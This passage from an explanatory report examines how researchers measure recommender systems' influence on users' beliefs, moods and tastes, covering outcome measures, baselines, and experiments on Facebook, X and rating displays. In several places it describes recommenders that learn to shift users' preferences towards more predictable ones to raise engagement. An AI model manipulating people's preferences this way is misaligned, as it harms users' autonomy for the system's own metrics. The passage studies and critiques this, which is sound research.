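| What the feed shows | Platform logs, or browser extensions that save each post | Whether the ranking favours a topic, source or tone | The user may scroll past all of it |
| Clicks and viewing time | Platform logs or browser extensions | What held the user's attention | Curiosity, disgust and autoplay look the same as interest |
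| Follows | Lists of followed accounts, before and after | A choice that outlasts the session | People follow some accounts to argue with them or keep an eye on them |
| Moods | Short questionnaires during the day, or emotional words in posts | How the user feels | Moods pass quickly, and people choose their words for an audience |
| Stated tastes | Ratings and rankings | How much the user says they like something | A number on the screen can shift the answer |
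| Beliefs | Factual questions, preferably with a measure of confidence | What the user takes to be true | Some people guess, and others give the answer that suits their side |
| Policy views | Agreement or disagreement with proposals | Political attitudes | One answer mixes beliefs about facts with values |
| Spending | Receipts, or prices that people offer for real goods | What the user will give up for something | People may buy whatever is easiest to find |
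| Voting | Official turnout records and surveys | Whether a change reached political behaviour | Ballots are secret, and most people would have voted the same way anyway |

The order is only approximate. Someone can buy with one tap a lamp that Amazon recommends, while their taste in music might take years to change. The right outcome to measure also depends on the criterion of manipulation. Ruth's case calls for a measure of belief, but if the complaint is that a feed has given people a habit they don't want, viewing time and questions about regret are a better start.

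### What a click leaves open

A new ranking can double the number of angry posts in a feed without changing the users, who may scroll past the extra posts. Exposure is still worth recording, because without that record nobody can tell whether a change in clicks comes from a change in the user or in the posts shown.

Clicks are only slightly better, because very different reactions leave the same record, as in Brown's example of the twelve-second view. Someone may click on a video about a faked moon landing just to laugh at it, so the click doesn't establish that they believe it. It doesn't establish that they want more such videos either, since people often find out whether they want something only by trying it. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about shopping. Customers usually browse and even buy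 before they have used the product, and many confirmed buyers later leave one-star reviews. A missing click is just as ambiguous, because the user may never have noticed the item.

A standard model of choice helps to separate the possibilities. In this model, a person picks the available option with the highest expected value:

value of option a = p₁u₁(a) + p₂u₂(a) + … + pₙuₙ(a)

Each p is the probability the person gives to one way the world might be, and each u is how much they would value the option if the world were that way. A recommender can therefore alter a choice by changing what is available, what the person believes (the p's) or what the person values (the u's), and the resulting click can be the same in all three cases.

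Suppose that Nadia finishes 20 videos in March, two of them about fasting, and 20 in June, eight of them about fasting. A change in her options, her beliefs or her tastes could explain the increase. Her feed may have offered her 100 videos each month, of which ten were about fasting in March and 40 in June, and she may have finished a fifth of what it offered on every subject. In that case only her options changed. Alternatively, the feed may have offered the same mixture in both months, but Nadia came to believe that fasting would lower her blood pressure, which she already wanted to do. Or her options and beliefs may have stayed the same while she acquired a taste for fasting videos, perhaps because she likes the presenters.

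To tell these explanations apart, the investigator first needs a record of everything the feed offered. If Nadia watched the same fraction of the fasting videos she was offered in both months, the change in options is enough to explain the log. A stricter test would offer her the same menu of videos in March and June. If her choices differ, the next step is to check whether her beliefs changed, for example by asking her in both months how likely she thinks it is that fasting lowers blood pressure. The investigator could also show her good evidence that it does not. If she then loses interest, she was probably watching because of the belief. If she accepts the evidence and keeps watching, a change in taste is more likely.

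These explanations can be true together, and a new belief may over time produce a new taste. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, warn that the boundary between a person's beliefs and preferences is hard to draw. The distinction still matters a great deal, because if only Nadia's options changed, she has no new belief or desire that could be called manipulated, although her viewing might be. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine that hides results from people who depend on it has something closer to coercive power over them.

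In online shops, too, a rise in sales would not show that a recommender had altered customers' tastes. Wan, Kumar and Li (2023), in *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?*, list several ways in which recommendations might help customers, such as showing products that suit them better, making the site easier to navigate or giving them more information. More information changes beliefs, and easier navigation changes which options a customer can reach without much effort. Sales could rise in any of these ways without a change in what customers like.

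Follows are more informative than clicks in one respect, because they persist, but they also complicate later measurements. On X, some candidate posts come from followed accounts, so a person who follows a new account on a whim changes which posts they can be shown later, and a month of different clicks may result from that one decision.

### Emotional words and moods

The best-known experiment on a feed's emotional effects measured the words in users' posts rather than their feelings. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. For some users, Facebook left out some of the posts that contained at least one positive word. For others, it left out some of the posts with negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending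 on the user, of being left out each time the feed loaded. For control groups, Facebook left out a similar share of posts at random.

The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in what users wrote. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. A fall of 0.1 points is one word in a thousand, and users in the experiment wrote fewer than 200 words each on average, so this comes to roughly one fewer positive word for every five or six people over the week. Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, was at most 0.02, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. Users who saw fewer positive posts also wrote about 3% fewer words.

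Kramer and colleagues concluded that the emotions friends express on Facebook influence people's own moods. The study caused an outcry, mostly about consent, and the journal's editor-in-chief published an expression of concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. The measurement was also a problem. The psychologist John Grohol complained to BuzzFeed News that the researchers never gave users a mood questionnaire.

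The software they used, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, compares each word with lists of emotional words. This method can treat "I am not happy" as positive because it contains "happy". More importantly, people can pick up one another's words without picking up the feelings behind them. Someone who sees fewer cheerful birthday messages may write fewer without feeling any different.

Kramer and colleagues anticipated this objection. If users were only copying, they argued, then hiding negative posts should not have led people to write more positive words. Galen Panger, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, pointed out that hiding one kind of post gives the other kind a larger share of the feed. Positive posts made up 46.8% of the total and negative ones 22.4%. If Facebook hid half the positive posts, and no post counted as both, the negative share would rise to about 29%. Users would have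 had proportionally more negative language to copy, so mimicry could still explain the result.

Later studies compared emotional words with what people said about their feelings. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) tested 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users and found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2. In the four studies in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) asked young adults how they felt at intervals during the day. Their answers neither predicted nor were predicted by the emotional words they used on Facebook. Human judges who read the same posts did much better, which suggests that the posts contained information about feelings that the word counts missed. The British Psychological Society reported that the number of emotional words in people's recorded conversations was also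 unrelated to their self-reported moods.

The experiment's very large sample can make up for a weak measure only if the errors are random, because random errors cancel out. Mimicry would push the words in the same direction in every user, and no sample size removes an error like that. In half of the models that Kross and colleagues simulated, more data produced a significant relationship between words and feelings in the wrong direction. The Facebook experiment is therefore strong evidence that a feed can slightly change what people write, but poor evidence that it changed how they felt.

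Kramer also co-wrote *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014), which is more careful about what it claims to measure. It found that rain affected the emotional content of people's Facebook posts and of their friends' posts in cities where it was dry, and it described its method as measuring the contagion of emotional *expression*.

### Falsified ratings and reported taste

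Researchers usually ask people what they like. Experiments since 2003 have shown how easily a recommender can affect their answers.

Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to rate films they had already rated. People who saw no predicted rating gave much the same rating as before. Others saw a "predicted" rating that was their own earlier rating moved up or down by one point. Their new ratings moved in the same direction, even though users could detect that a system was manipulating its predictions.

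These people were remembering films, perhaps vaguely, so they may just have used the number to fill a gap in their memory. Gediminas Adomavicius and three colleagues ruled that out by having people watch something new and rate it straight away. They published the experiments in 2013 as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*. An earlier workshop version, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), gives the details.

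In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy. Beforehand, some saw a recommender's prediction that they would rate it 1.5 out of 5, and others saw a prediction of 4.5. Both predictions were invented. The first group rated the episode 2.78 on average and the second 3.48, while people who saw no prediction rated it 3.22. Cohen's d was 0.71, far larger than any effect in the Facebook experiment.

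The second experiment used a real recommender and 197 new participants. The system showed some of them its true prediction and added or subtracted 1.5 stars for others. Ratings in the raised group ended up about half a star above those in the lowered group. Showing the true prediction made no difference compared with showing none, so the shift came from the falsification rather than from seeing a number. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes with predictions that were wrong by up to 1.5 stars in either direction, and their ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for every star of error. The effect varied a lot between people, and a few people's ratings moved slightly away from the prediction.

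In their 2022 review, Adomavicius and colleagues give 0.35 as the typical shift. That matches the results for jokes, but the television experiments imply a smaller shift. Dividing each difference by the three stars between the high and low predictions gives about 0.23 in the first experiment and 0.17 in the second.

The shift in ratings could mean that the predictions changed what people liked or only what they said they liked. In the first experiment, some participants saw the invented prediction after the episode had finished, when it could no longer affect their enjoyment while watching. It still shifted their ratings by 0.55 stars, compared with 0.70 when people saw it beforehand, a difference well within chance. The researchers concluded that the prediction probably influences people when they work out their answer. When the system was described as an early prototype with tentative predictions,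 the effect fell to 0.25 stars, which was too small to distinguish from no effect. People apparently treated the prediction partly as information and discounted it when it seemed unreliable.

Many psychologists think that people often have no settled opinion of a show until somebody asks, and then form one from whatever is in their mind. If so, the prediction may have helped to create the participants' preference rather than distorting their report of an existing one. A good test would be to ask them again a week later without showing the prediction, or to see whether they chose to watch another episode. According to the review, there was little research on whether the effect lasts even a day.

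Later work found the same effect with films and songs, and also when users saw other users' average rating instead of a personal prediction. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) tested seven display designs. Graphical displays reduced the effect, but none of the designs eliminated it. However, a plain list of recommended items with no predicted ratings produced no detectable bias.

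That last finding limits what these experiments can establish about social media, since TikTok and YouTube don't tell people how much they will enjoy a video. Carroll and colleagues add that a recommender usually can't inflate the ratings users see. In these experiments, the researchers falsified the ratings, and the algorithm only supplied the numbers they altered. The experiments do establish that a survey about taste can pick up the influence of the interface. If one version of a site shows ratings and another hides them, a difference in how much users say they like the items may only be a difference in how they answer.

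### Does money give a better answer?

Participants had no money at stake when they gave ratings, so they may not have cared much about accuracy. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), the same team had people name prices for digital songs, with real purchases depending on their answers. Invented recommendations changed the prices people offered, and so did real recommendations that the researchers had altered. The effect remained in a third experiment, where everyone had to listen to a sample of each song first, which should have made them surer of their own opinion. The experiments had 169 participants in total, all college students, according to a summary by the researchers reposted on The Lowdown Blog (2018). The review reports that prices rose by almost 20% for each extra star, while the Carlson School, the University of Minnesota business school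 where two of the researchers worked, reports 10 to 15%.

Careless form-filling evidently doesn't explain the whole effect. But people gave these prices, like the ratings, immediately after seeing a number on a screen, and nobody found out whether the buyers later regretted the prices or played the songs more often.

*Songs of a Future Past* (Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli, 2018) measured which songs people chose instead of how much they would pay. Its 1,107 participants, nearly all students, came to computer labs and were offered ten American hits from 1968 that hardly any of them knew. They could listen for as long as they liked and then download up to two songs, at €0.99 each, from a budget of €1.98. Some saw star ratings or download counts based on the choices of an earlier control group. Others chose a first song and then got a recommendation for a second, based on what else control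 participants with the same first choice had downloaded.

None of these signals had any real effect on which songs did well, although people listened to more songs when they saw the signals. Position on the screen did affect which songs did well, and so did replacing the full display with a list that showed three songs at a time. Here, changing people's options, or at least how easily they could reach them, changed their choices, while apparent information about quality did not.

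This result is compatible with the price experiments. The stars reflected real choices by similar people, whereas the price experiments used invented or altered predictions. In the television study, true predictions had made no difference either. The researchers also chose ten songs to keep people from relying on shortcuts. People can listen to ten songs properly, but not to the millions on a real site. And because the experimenters gave participants the money, choosing badly cost them very little. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that people choose differently because they rate or price things differently.

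### Beliefs, policy views and votes

The experiments on ratings suggest some precautions for measuring beliefs. To find out whether Ruth believes that the Democrats stole the election, an investigator should ask her how sure she is, away from the feed, both before and after she uses it. A move from 50% to 60% confidence is a change in belief even if her yes-or-no answer stays the same. Asking again some weeks later would show whether the change had lasted. Some people who don't believe the election was stolen will still say it was, to express their dislike of the Democrats. Small payments for correct answers can reduce this, but only if participants accept the researchers' answer as correct, and they may not trust researchers to judge whether an election was stolen.

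Changes in policy views are harder to interpret. If Ruth begins to support stricter identity checks at polling stations, she may have come to think that fraud is common, or she may still think it is rare but care more about preventing it. Researchers who ask only about the policy can't tell which. They should also ask how common she thinks fraud is, particularly if they want to judge whether she was responding to evidence.

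Many critics of recommenders care most about votes, but votes are a poor measure of changes in belief. In the United States, researchers can check official records to see whether a person voted, but they have to rely on the person's word about whom they voted for. And a change in belief affects whom someone votes for only if it is large enough to alter their choice between a few candidates. If Ruth was going to vote Republican anyway, she could come to believe everything in the videos without changing her vote. An experiment that finds no effect on votes may therefore have missed a real effect on beliefs. Conversely, an effect on votes may not reflect a change in belief, since a feed could get Ruth to vote just by reminding her that it was election day.

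## Choosing what to compare the user with

After measuring how Ruth's attitudes changed while she was using YouTube, an investigator has to choose a baseline. The size of the recommender's effect, and even its direction, can depend on that choice.

### The outcome nobody sees

Statisticians define the treatment effect in terms of potential outcomes, which are the outcomes a person would have in each of the situations under comparison. If Yᵢ(1) is the outcome for person i with the recommender and Yᵢ(0) the outcome without it, the effect on that person is

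τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

Ruth spent last autumn either with the recommender or without it, so an investigator can observe only one of the two outcomes. Having her switch it off this autumn would not reveal the other outcome, because the news will be different and she has already watched last year's videos.

Researchers therefore usually estimate an average. If they randomly assign many people to the recommender or the baseline, the two groups should be otherwise similar, and the difference between their mean scores estimates the average of Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). That average may not match the effect on any individual user. If a feed made half its users ten points more hostile to the other party and the rest ten points less hostile, the average effect would be zero, even though every user had changed.

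Researchers who randomise still have to choose a baseline. Without YouTube's recommender, Ruth might have a chronological feed, get videos picked by different software, or have deleted the app. The numbers in this example are invented. A polarisation score from 0 to 100 measures how much more warmly Ruth feels towards her own party than towards the other one. She scores 50 at the start and 58 after six months with the recommender. The table shows what she would have scored after the same six months in other circumstances.

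| Compared with | Ruth's score | "Effect" of the recommender | Question this answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth at the start | 50 | 8 | How much did she change while she was using it? |
| A chronological feed | 56 | 2 | What does the ranking add, if she stays on the platform and follows the same accounts? |
| No platform | 53 | 5 | What difference does using the platform make to her? |
| Random items | 51 | 7 | What difference does it make that software chooses the items instead of drawing them by lot? |
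| A rival recommender | Depends on the rival | Depends on the rival | Would another design have changed her less? |

Ruth would have moved 3 points without the platform. Using it with a chronological feed adds another 3, and the ranking adds the last 2. The platform could truthfully report an effect of 2 by comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one, and its critics could truthfully report an effect of 5 by comparing the ranked feed with not using the platform.

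### The user's earlier self

A before-and-after comparison is the easiest, since it needs only Ruth's own scores. But it measures the recommender's effect only if her scores would otherwise have stayed the same. In their paper on manipulation by AI systems, Carroll and colleagues point out that using a person's initial state as the baseline for harm implies that any significant change is harmful. But people change without being manipulated, and many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps its users informed.

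Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that preferences shift with age, with hunger, and even after making a choice, since people often value an option more once they have picked it. Ruth might well have grown more hostile to the other party during an election campaign whatever she watched. Some of that hostility could come from learning. If she finds out that the party's candidate wants to close her local hospital, she has a reason to like the party less.

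A before-and-after comparison can also miss an effect. Suppose Ruth's hostility would have faded from 50 to 45 after the election, but the recommender kept it at 50. The comparison would show no change, although the recommender had an effect of 5 points. And if she had used other recommenders before the first measurement, her starting score would already partly reflect their influence.

### A chronological feed

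Chronological feeds are perhaps the most common baseline in practice, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). In the best-known example, Twitter kept a random control group of nearly two million daily active accounts on a feed without algorithmic personalisation. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used this group to measure how much more exposure the algorithm gave to some political groups than to others. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) calculates an account's amplification more simply, as the number of its tweets in users' engagement-based timelines minus the number in their chronological ones. Both measures are treatment effects on what people see rather than on what they believe.

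A chronological feed is a useful baseline because it leaves the platform and the user's list of followed accounts unchanged, so any difference comes from the ranking and whatever else the algorithm adds. It is also easy to explain, and many people have used one. But it isn't neutral, because it gives more space to accounts that post more often. If Ruth follows a campaign that posts 40 times a day and a friend who posts once a day, her feed will contain 40 campaign posts for each post from her friend.

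*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) builds this into a model of Italian public debate on Twitter between 2018 and 2022. In the model, a chronological feed makes the visibility of politicians and news outlets proportional to how much they post. When the researchers fitted the model to people's retweets, visibility rose less than proportionally with posting. By this estimate, switching to a chronological feed would favour the accounts that post most.

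An audit of Twitter, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), found that news made up 3.26% of the tweets people saw in the chronological timeline and only 0.94% in the algorithmic one. The news in the chronological timeline also came from more extreme sources and agreed more with the user's politics. So a chronological feed could itself be polarising. If it had taken Ruth to 60, the ranking measured against it would have had an effect of −2, even though she would have ended up less polarised without the platform.

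Ruth's list of followed accounts is another problem, because she may have found many of them through the recommender. Switching her to a chronological feed keeps those accounts, so the baseline may already include part of the influence the investigator wants to measure. If Ruth would have scored 54, not 56, with a chronological feed containing only accounts she had found herself, then the recommender's effect was 4 points, and the usual comparison would miss half of it.

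The two feeds can also affect each other. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) had each test account on X browse both, and warns that responses in one may change what the platform infers about the user and so alter the other. Influence between users is harder to remove. If only Ruth switches to the chronological feed, the people she follows will still read algorithmic feeds and write posts that do well there, and those posts will fill her feed. Pisani and colleagues argue that experiments on individuals often miss collective effects of this kind. Switching one user shows the effect of opting out, which may be very different from the effect of the platform abolishing the ranking.

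### No platform, random items or a rival

Comparing Ruth with a version of herself who has left the platform avoids the problem of the accounts she follows, and researchers have run experiments in which people deactivate Facebook. But this comparison measures the effect of the ranking together with that of everything else the platform does, including showing her advertisements and messages from friends. *Lecture II* (2024), on justice in the distribution of attention, gives the example of a noticeboard outside a village shop, which amplifies the people who pin notices to it, compared with having no board. The lecture distinguishes passively gathering an audience in this way from actively distributing messages to its members. In Ruth's case, the 5 points include the effects of both.

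The "no platform" comparison also depends on what Ruth would do with her evenings instead. If she watched partisan television, her polarisation might reach 60, and the platform would appear to have reduced it. The comparison would be correct about the effect of leaving, but it would be a poor reason to call the platform harmless.

Random items remove the software's judgment about what Ruth should see, but someone still has to choose which items to draw from. If they come from the accounts she follows, earlier recommendations still influence the result. If they come from all of YouTube, most will be in languages she doesn't speak or on subjects she doesn't care about, and she may leave. Random items can also affect her themselves. In the invented example, they leave Ruth at 51, two points below where she would be with no platform, perhaps because cookery videos take up time she would have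 spent on political news. Two of the 7 points in that comparison therefore come from the random feed calming her.

Engineers usually use a rival recommender as the baseline because they have to choose between designs. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Netflix that estimates what its recommenders would have done, and how much people would have watched, without a particular title or a particular decision about the model. This comparison is realistic because a company could adopt the alternative, but it misses any fault that both recommenders share. If both would take Ruth to 58, the effect is zero whether or not either one manipulated her.

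### Predicting the natural preference shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a five-step method for estimating a recommender's influence before deployment. The method compares the preference shift the recommender would induce with the natural preference shift, which is how users' preferences would have changed without the recommender's influence.

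1. Collect logs from earlier recommenders that show which items each user was offered and which they chose.
2. Train a neural network on the logs to guess each user's current preferences. Nobody can observe preferences, so the researchers test the guesses indirectly. They assume a rule that turns preferences into choices, and train the network until the choices it predicts match the real ones. In their rule, the chance of choosing an item is proportional to e^(βu·x), multiplied by how common the item is in the list on offer. Here u is a list of numbers for the user's preferences, x is a similar list for the item, u·x is the item's value to the user, and β measures how consistently people choose what they value most.
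3. Simulate the new recommender. It offers a list of items, the simulated user chooses one, and the network updates its guess about the user's preferences. Many repetitions show where preferences are likely to go.
4. Simulate a recommender that picks items at random, and treat the result as the natural preference shift. Ideally the comparison would be with users who could see all the content there is and had full control over how their tastes developed. Since no such users exist, random items serve as an approximation.
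5. Measure how far apart the two sets of preferences are. For every item the user chose with the new recommender, subtract its value under the natural preferences from its value under the preferences that the recommender induced, and add up the differences:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ(induced) − xₜ·uₜ(natural)]

E stands for the average over many simulated runs. Suppose that Nadia, the viewer of fasting videos, chooses three of them. She values them at 9, 9 and 8 with her induced preferences, but would have valued them at 6, 4 and 2 with her natural preferences. The differences are 3, 5 and 6, so D is 14. The paper calls D a distance, but D can be negative, and it doesn't measure any change in how she feels about videos she didn't choose.

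Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences they knew because they had programmed them. They made users with some preferences more predictable than users with others, so a recommender could gain by shifting users towards the more predictable preferences. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, but users with natural preferences would have valued the same items at −1.09, which makes D 8.58. For a recommender that looked only at the next choice, D was 3.70. The researchers then retrained the long-term recommender with extra rewards for items that users would also have valued with their initial and natural preferences. D fell to 0.71, and engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28, although the researchers call this loss slight.

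These figures rely on knowing the users' true preferences. When the researchers used the network's guesses instead, D for the original long-term recommender was only 3.53, less than half its true value. The retrained version still had a lower D, at 1.54. So the method might show which of two recommenders changes people more, but its estimate of the size of the change could be badly wrong.

Real users sometimes click on things they hate, but the choice rule treats a click as a sign of value. Real logs also come from people whom earlier recommenders have influenced. To deal with this influence, the researchers add a network that infers a user's initial preferences from later choices, so that they can rerun the history from those preferences with another recommender. Nobody could check the result directly against real data, because no log records what the user would have done with the other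 recommender.

### Delicate states

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing a recommender's incentive to influence people, rather than measuring how much it influences them. The paper calls part of the world delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify what a good condition for it would be, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A user's political beliefs are a good example, because designers shouldn't decide what the user ought to believe, and a system with an incentive to change those beliefs could harm the user.

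Suppose that showing Ruth a video about election fraud earns a click today and also makes her keener on such videos, which earns more clicks next month. Ordinary training for long-term engagement rewards the recommender for both. Farquhar and colleagues keep the first reward but remove the second by calculating future clicks as if her beliefs had developed in some default way. If a is the recommender's action, ā a default action and Z the delicate state, they score the action by

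U(a, Z(ā))

which is the reward for doing a while Ruth's beliefs develop as they would have after ā. The recommender can still respond to her beliefs if they change for other reasons, but it gains nothing from changing them.

This again requires a baseline. The designers can simulate how the user's beliefs would change under a default recommender, assume a rule for how beliefs usually change, or assume her beliefs stay as they are now. Farquhar and colleagues prefer the first option when a good simulation is available.

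Removing the incentive is enough only if the state is also stable, meaning that accidental influences on it are unlikely to do harm. A stable state can still be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. In a simulation of a news recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. A recommender can therefore change Ruth's beliefs without having any incentive to do so. Because the method only addresses the recommender's incentives, evidence that a platform uses it would not show that its users are unaffected.

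### Does the baseline hide a value judgement?

The word "natural" makes a shift sound acceptable, and "delicate" implies that systems should leave a state alone. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that neither method considers whether users welcome the change. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't. If a recommender gave him a taste for them, his preferences would depart from their natural course, but he would be delighted.

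A person's preferences may also develop badly without a recommender. Kanwal and Tran argue that a baseline of no intervention fails when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Vasanti, who thought abuse was a normal part of a woman's life, might have kept thinking so without a feed that showed her how other women lived. A comparison with her natural shift would make such a feed look suspicious because it had changed her mind.

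Carroll and colleagues partly answer this objection by proposing the natural shift as only one example of a "safe" shift, meaning one they trust not to be especially problematic. They accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, and they also penalise departures from users' initial preferences to avoid relying on a single standard. This is reasonable for a screening test, where a large departure is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that anything is wrong. It would be a mistake to report a large D as a measure of manipulation.

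Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical decision. Designers who use their method don't have to rank political beliefs, but they still have to choose which parts of a person a system should have no incentive to influence. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) gives the decision to users by defining the baseline feed as the content a user agrees to see. That is fairer than letting the platform choose, but a user can agree to a chronological feed without knowing how it will affect them.

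The objection has much less force against the measurement itself. Saying that Ruth ended up 2 points more polarised than she would have been with a chronological feed does not imply that such a feed is good. The judgement comes in when someone calls 2 points *the* effect, or treats the baseline as neutral. The word "amplification" encourages this because people often use it without stating the comparison. *Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) lists comparison with a baseline algorithm as only one of the word's three common meanings, alongside mere distribution and a lack of user agency. *Bridging Policy and Research under the DSA* (ISD, 2026), a research agenda on platform risks, measures unequal amplification against "a neutral or alternative baseline". Since no neutral baseline is available, it would be better to specify which alternative is used.

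Later work has mostly accepted that this choice involves value judgments. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues define influence as a difference from how a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions would have developed if the system had done nothing, and acknowledge that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice. They give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them if a system turned him into a believer. His current and later preferences imply different actions for the system. Replacing the conspiracy theories with exercise, which Bob hates now but would come to love, can make the same influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics, so one can't use the formal model to decide whether Bob's later preferences deserve respect.

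The paper also shows that judging a system by the preferences users would naturally have had doesn't always protect them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek dreams of being a poet but would never pursue it on his own. An assistant that served his natural preferences would push him into poetry, which he would then hate. The researchers consider a more cautious standard, which allows only systems that are at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. In many cases, including Bob's, only inaction meets this standard.

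Kanwal and Tran instead propose limits on how far and how fast a system may move people's preferences away from where a reference system would have taken them. The reference depends on the setting, and might be a system that intervenes as little as possible or, in education, a human tutor. They describe the choice of reference as partly a normative commitment, and it can easily determine whether a system is found to exceed the limits. If a regulator capped a platform's effect on Ruth's final polarisation score at 4 points, the recommender in the invented example would comply when compared with a chronological feed but not when compared with no platform.

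## Experiments that switch a recommendation algorithm on or off

Researchers can compare an algorithmic feed with a chronological one by randomly assigning people to one or the other. In 2020, academics working with Meta took some Facebook and Instagram users off the algorithm for three months and detected no change in their political attitudes. In 2023, academics working without X's cooperation put some X users on the algorithm for seven weeks, and those users became more conservative on several issues. Both results may be right, because taking an algorithm away from people who have used it for years need not have the opposite effect to introducing it.

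### From recruitment to the final survey

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage of the X experiment. In July 2023 the polling company YouGov contacted 13,265 members of its American panel. The researchers excluded about a quarter of them, who did not use X at least several times a month. Of the rest, 6,043 agreed to take part and completed a first survey about their party, how warmly they felt towards Democrats and Republicans, and how they used X. At the time, 76% used the default algorithmic For You feed and 24% used the chronological Following feed.

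The survey randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds with equal probability. Participants then selected their assigned feed themselves in X. They received two reminders to stick to it, and $2.50 for doing so and returning for a second survey about seven weeks later. In total, 4,965 people returned.

Random assignment matters because people who choose different feeds may differ in other ways. For example, the chronological users were slightly older and more likely to have a college degree. The researchers therefore compared only people who had started with the same feed. Among those who started on the chronological feed, the difference between people moved to the algorithmic feed and people who were not moved is the effect of switching the algorithm on. The same comparison among the algorithmic users gives the effect of switching it off.

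Surveys record opinions, but not what people saw or did. Gauthier and colleagues collected the lists of followed accounts of 2,387 participants who shared their usernames. They also paid participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, though only 599 people ran it at the end of the study. A platform has far more complete logs and can alter someone's feed without telling them. In one of the Meta experiments, participants did not know which version of the feed they had. The X participants did know, which may have affected how some of them answered the second survey. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), an eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky, the researchers told participants that they might or might not notice a difference in their feed and asked them to use the site as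 usual.

### Being assigned to a feed and using it

Some participants ignore their assignment. In the X study, 85% of people reported keeping to the assigned feed always or most of the time, and the browser extension recorded 89% compliance among those who ran it. Dropping participants who didn't comply would undo the benefit of random assignment, because people who go back to their old feed after two days probably differ from those who stick with the assigned one. Researchers therefore usually compare everyone according to the feed they were assigned, which gives the "intention-to-treat" effect.

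This effect is smaller than the effect of using the feed. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to each feed, and 30% of people would hold some opinion whichever feed they used. Using the algorithmic feed adds another 10 percentage points. In the algorithmic group 850 people use the algorithm, and in the chronological group 150 people use it anyway. The opinion then has 300 + 85 = 385 supporters in the first group and 300 + 15 = 315 in the second, so the effect of assignment is 7 points. To recover the effect of use, divide by the difference in how many people used the algorithm:

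effect of use = effect of assignment ÷ (share using it in the algorithmic group − share using it in the chronological group)

Here that is 7 ÷ (0.85 − 0.15) = 10 points. The calculation assumes that assignment affects opinions only through the feed and that nobody does the opposite of what they are told. The result applies only to people who use whichever feed they are assigned, not to those who would use the algorithm regardless.

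Gauthier and colleagues describe their two sets of estimates as very similar. By the formula, though, 85% compliance makes the effect of using the feed about 1.4 times the effect of being assigned to it, so an effect of 4.7 points would become about 6.6. Their main figures are therefore probably somewhat lower than the feed's effect on people who use it.

### Dropout and lucky results

About a fifth of the X participants never completed the second survey. This would bias the results if different kinds of people left the two groups. If the algorithmic feed drove liberals out of the study, for instance, the remaining users would look more conservative even if nobody had changed their mind. The dropout rate was almost the same for both feeds, but slightly higher among people who had to change feeds (22.7%) than among those who did not (20.9%).

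Gauthier and colleagues used a method called Lee bounds to check how much dropout could have affected their results. Suppose two groups start with 100 people each, and 80 remain in the group that kept its feed but 78 in the group that switched. Some opinion is held by 16 of the 80 (20%) and 20 of the 78 (25.6%), a difference of 5.6 points. The first group has two extra people, who might have dropped out if made to switch. If both hold the opinion, removing them leaves 14 out of 78, and the difference grows to 7.7 points. If neither does, removing them leaves 16 out of 78, and the difference shrinks to 5.1 points. Apart from sampling error, the true effect on people who would have stayed in either case should lie between these bounds. The researchers concluded from their own bounds that dropout did not explain their results.

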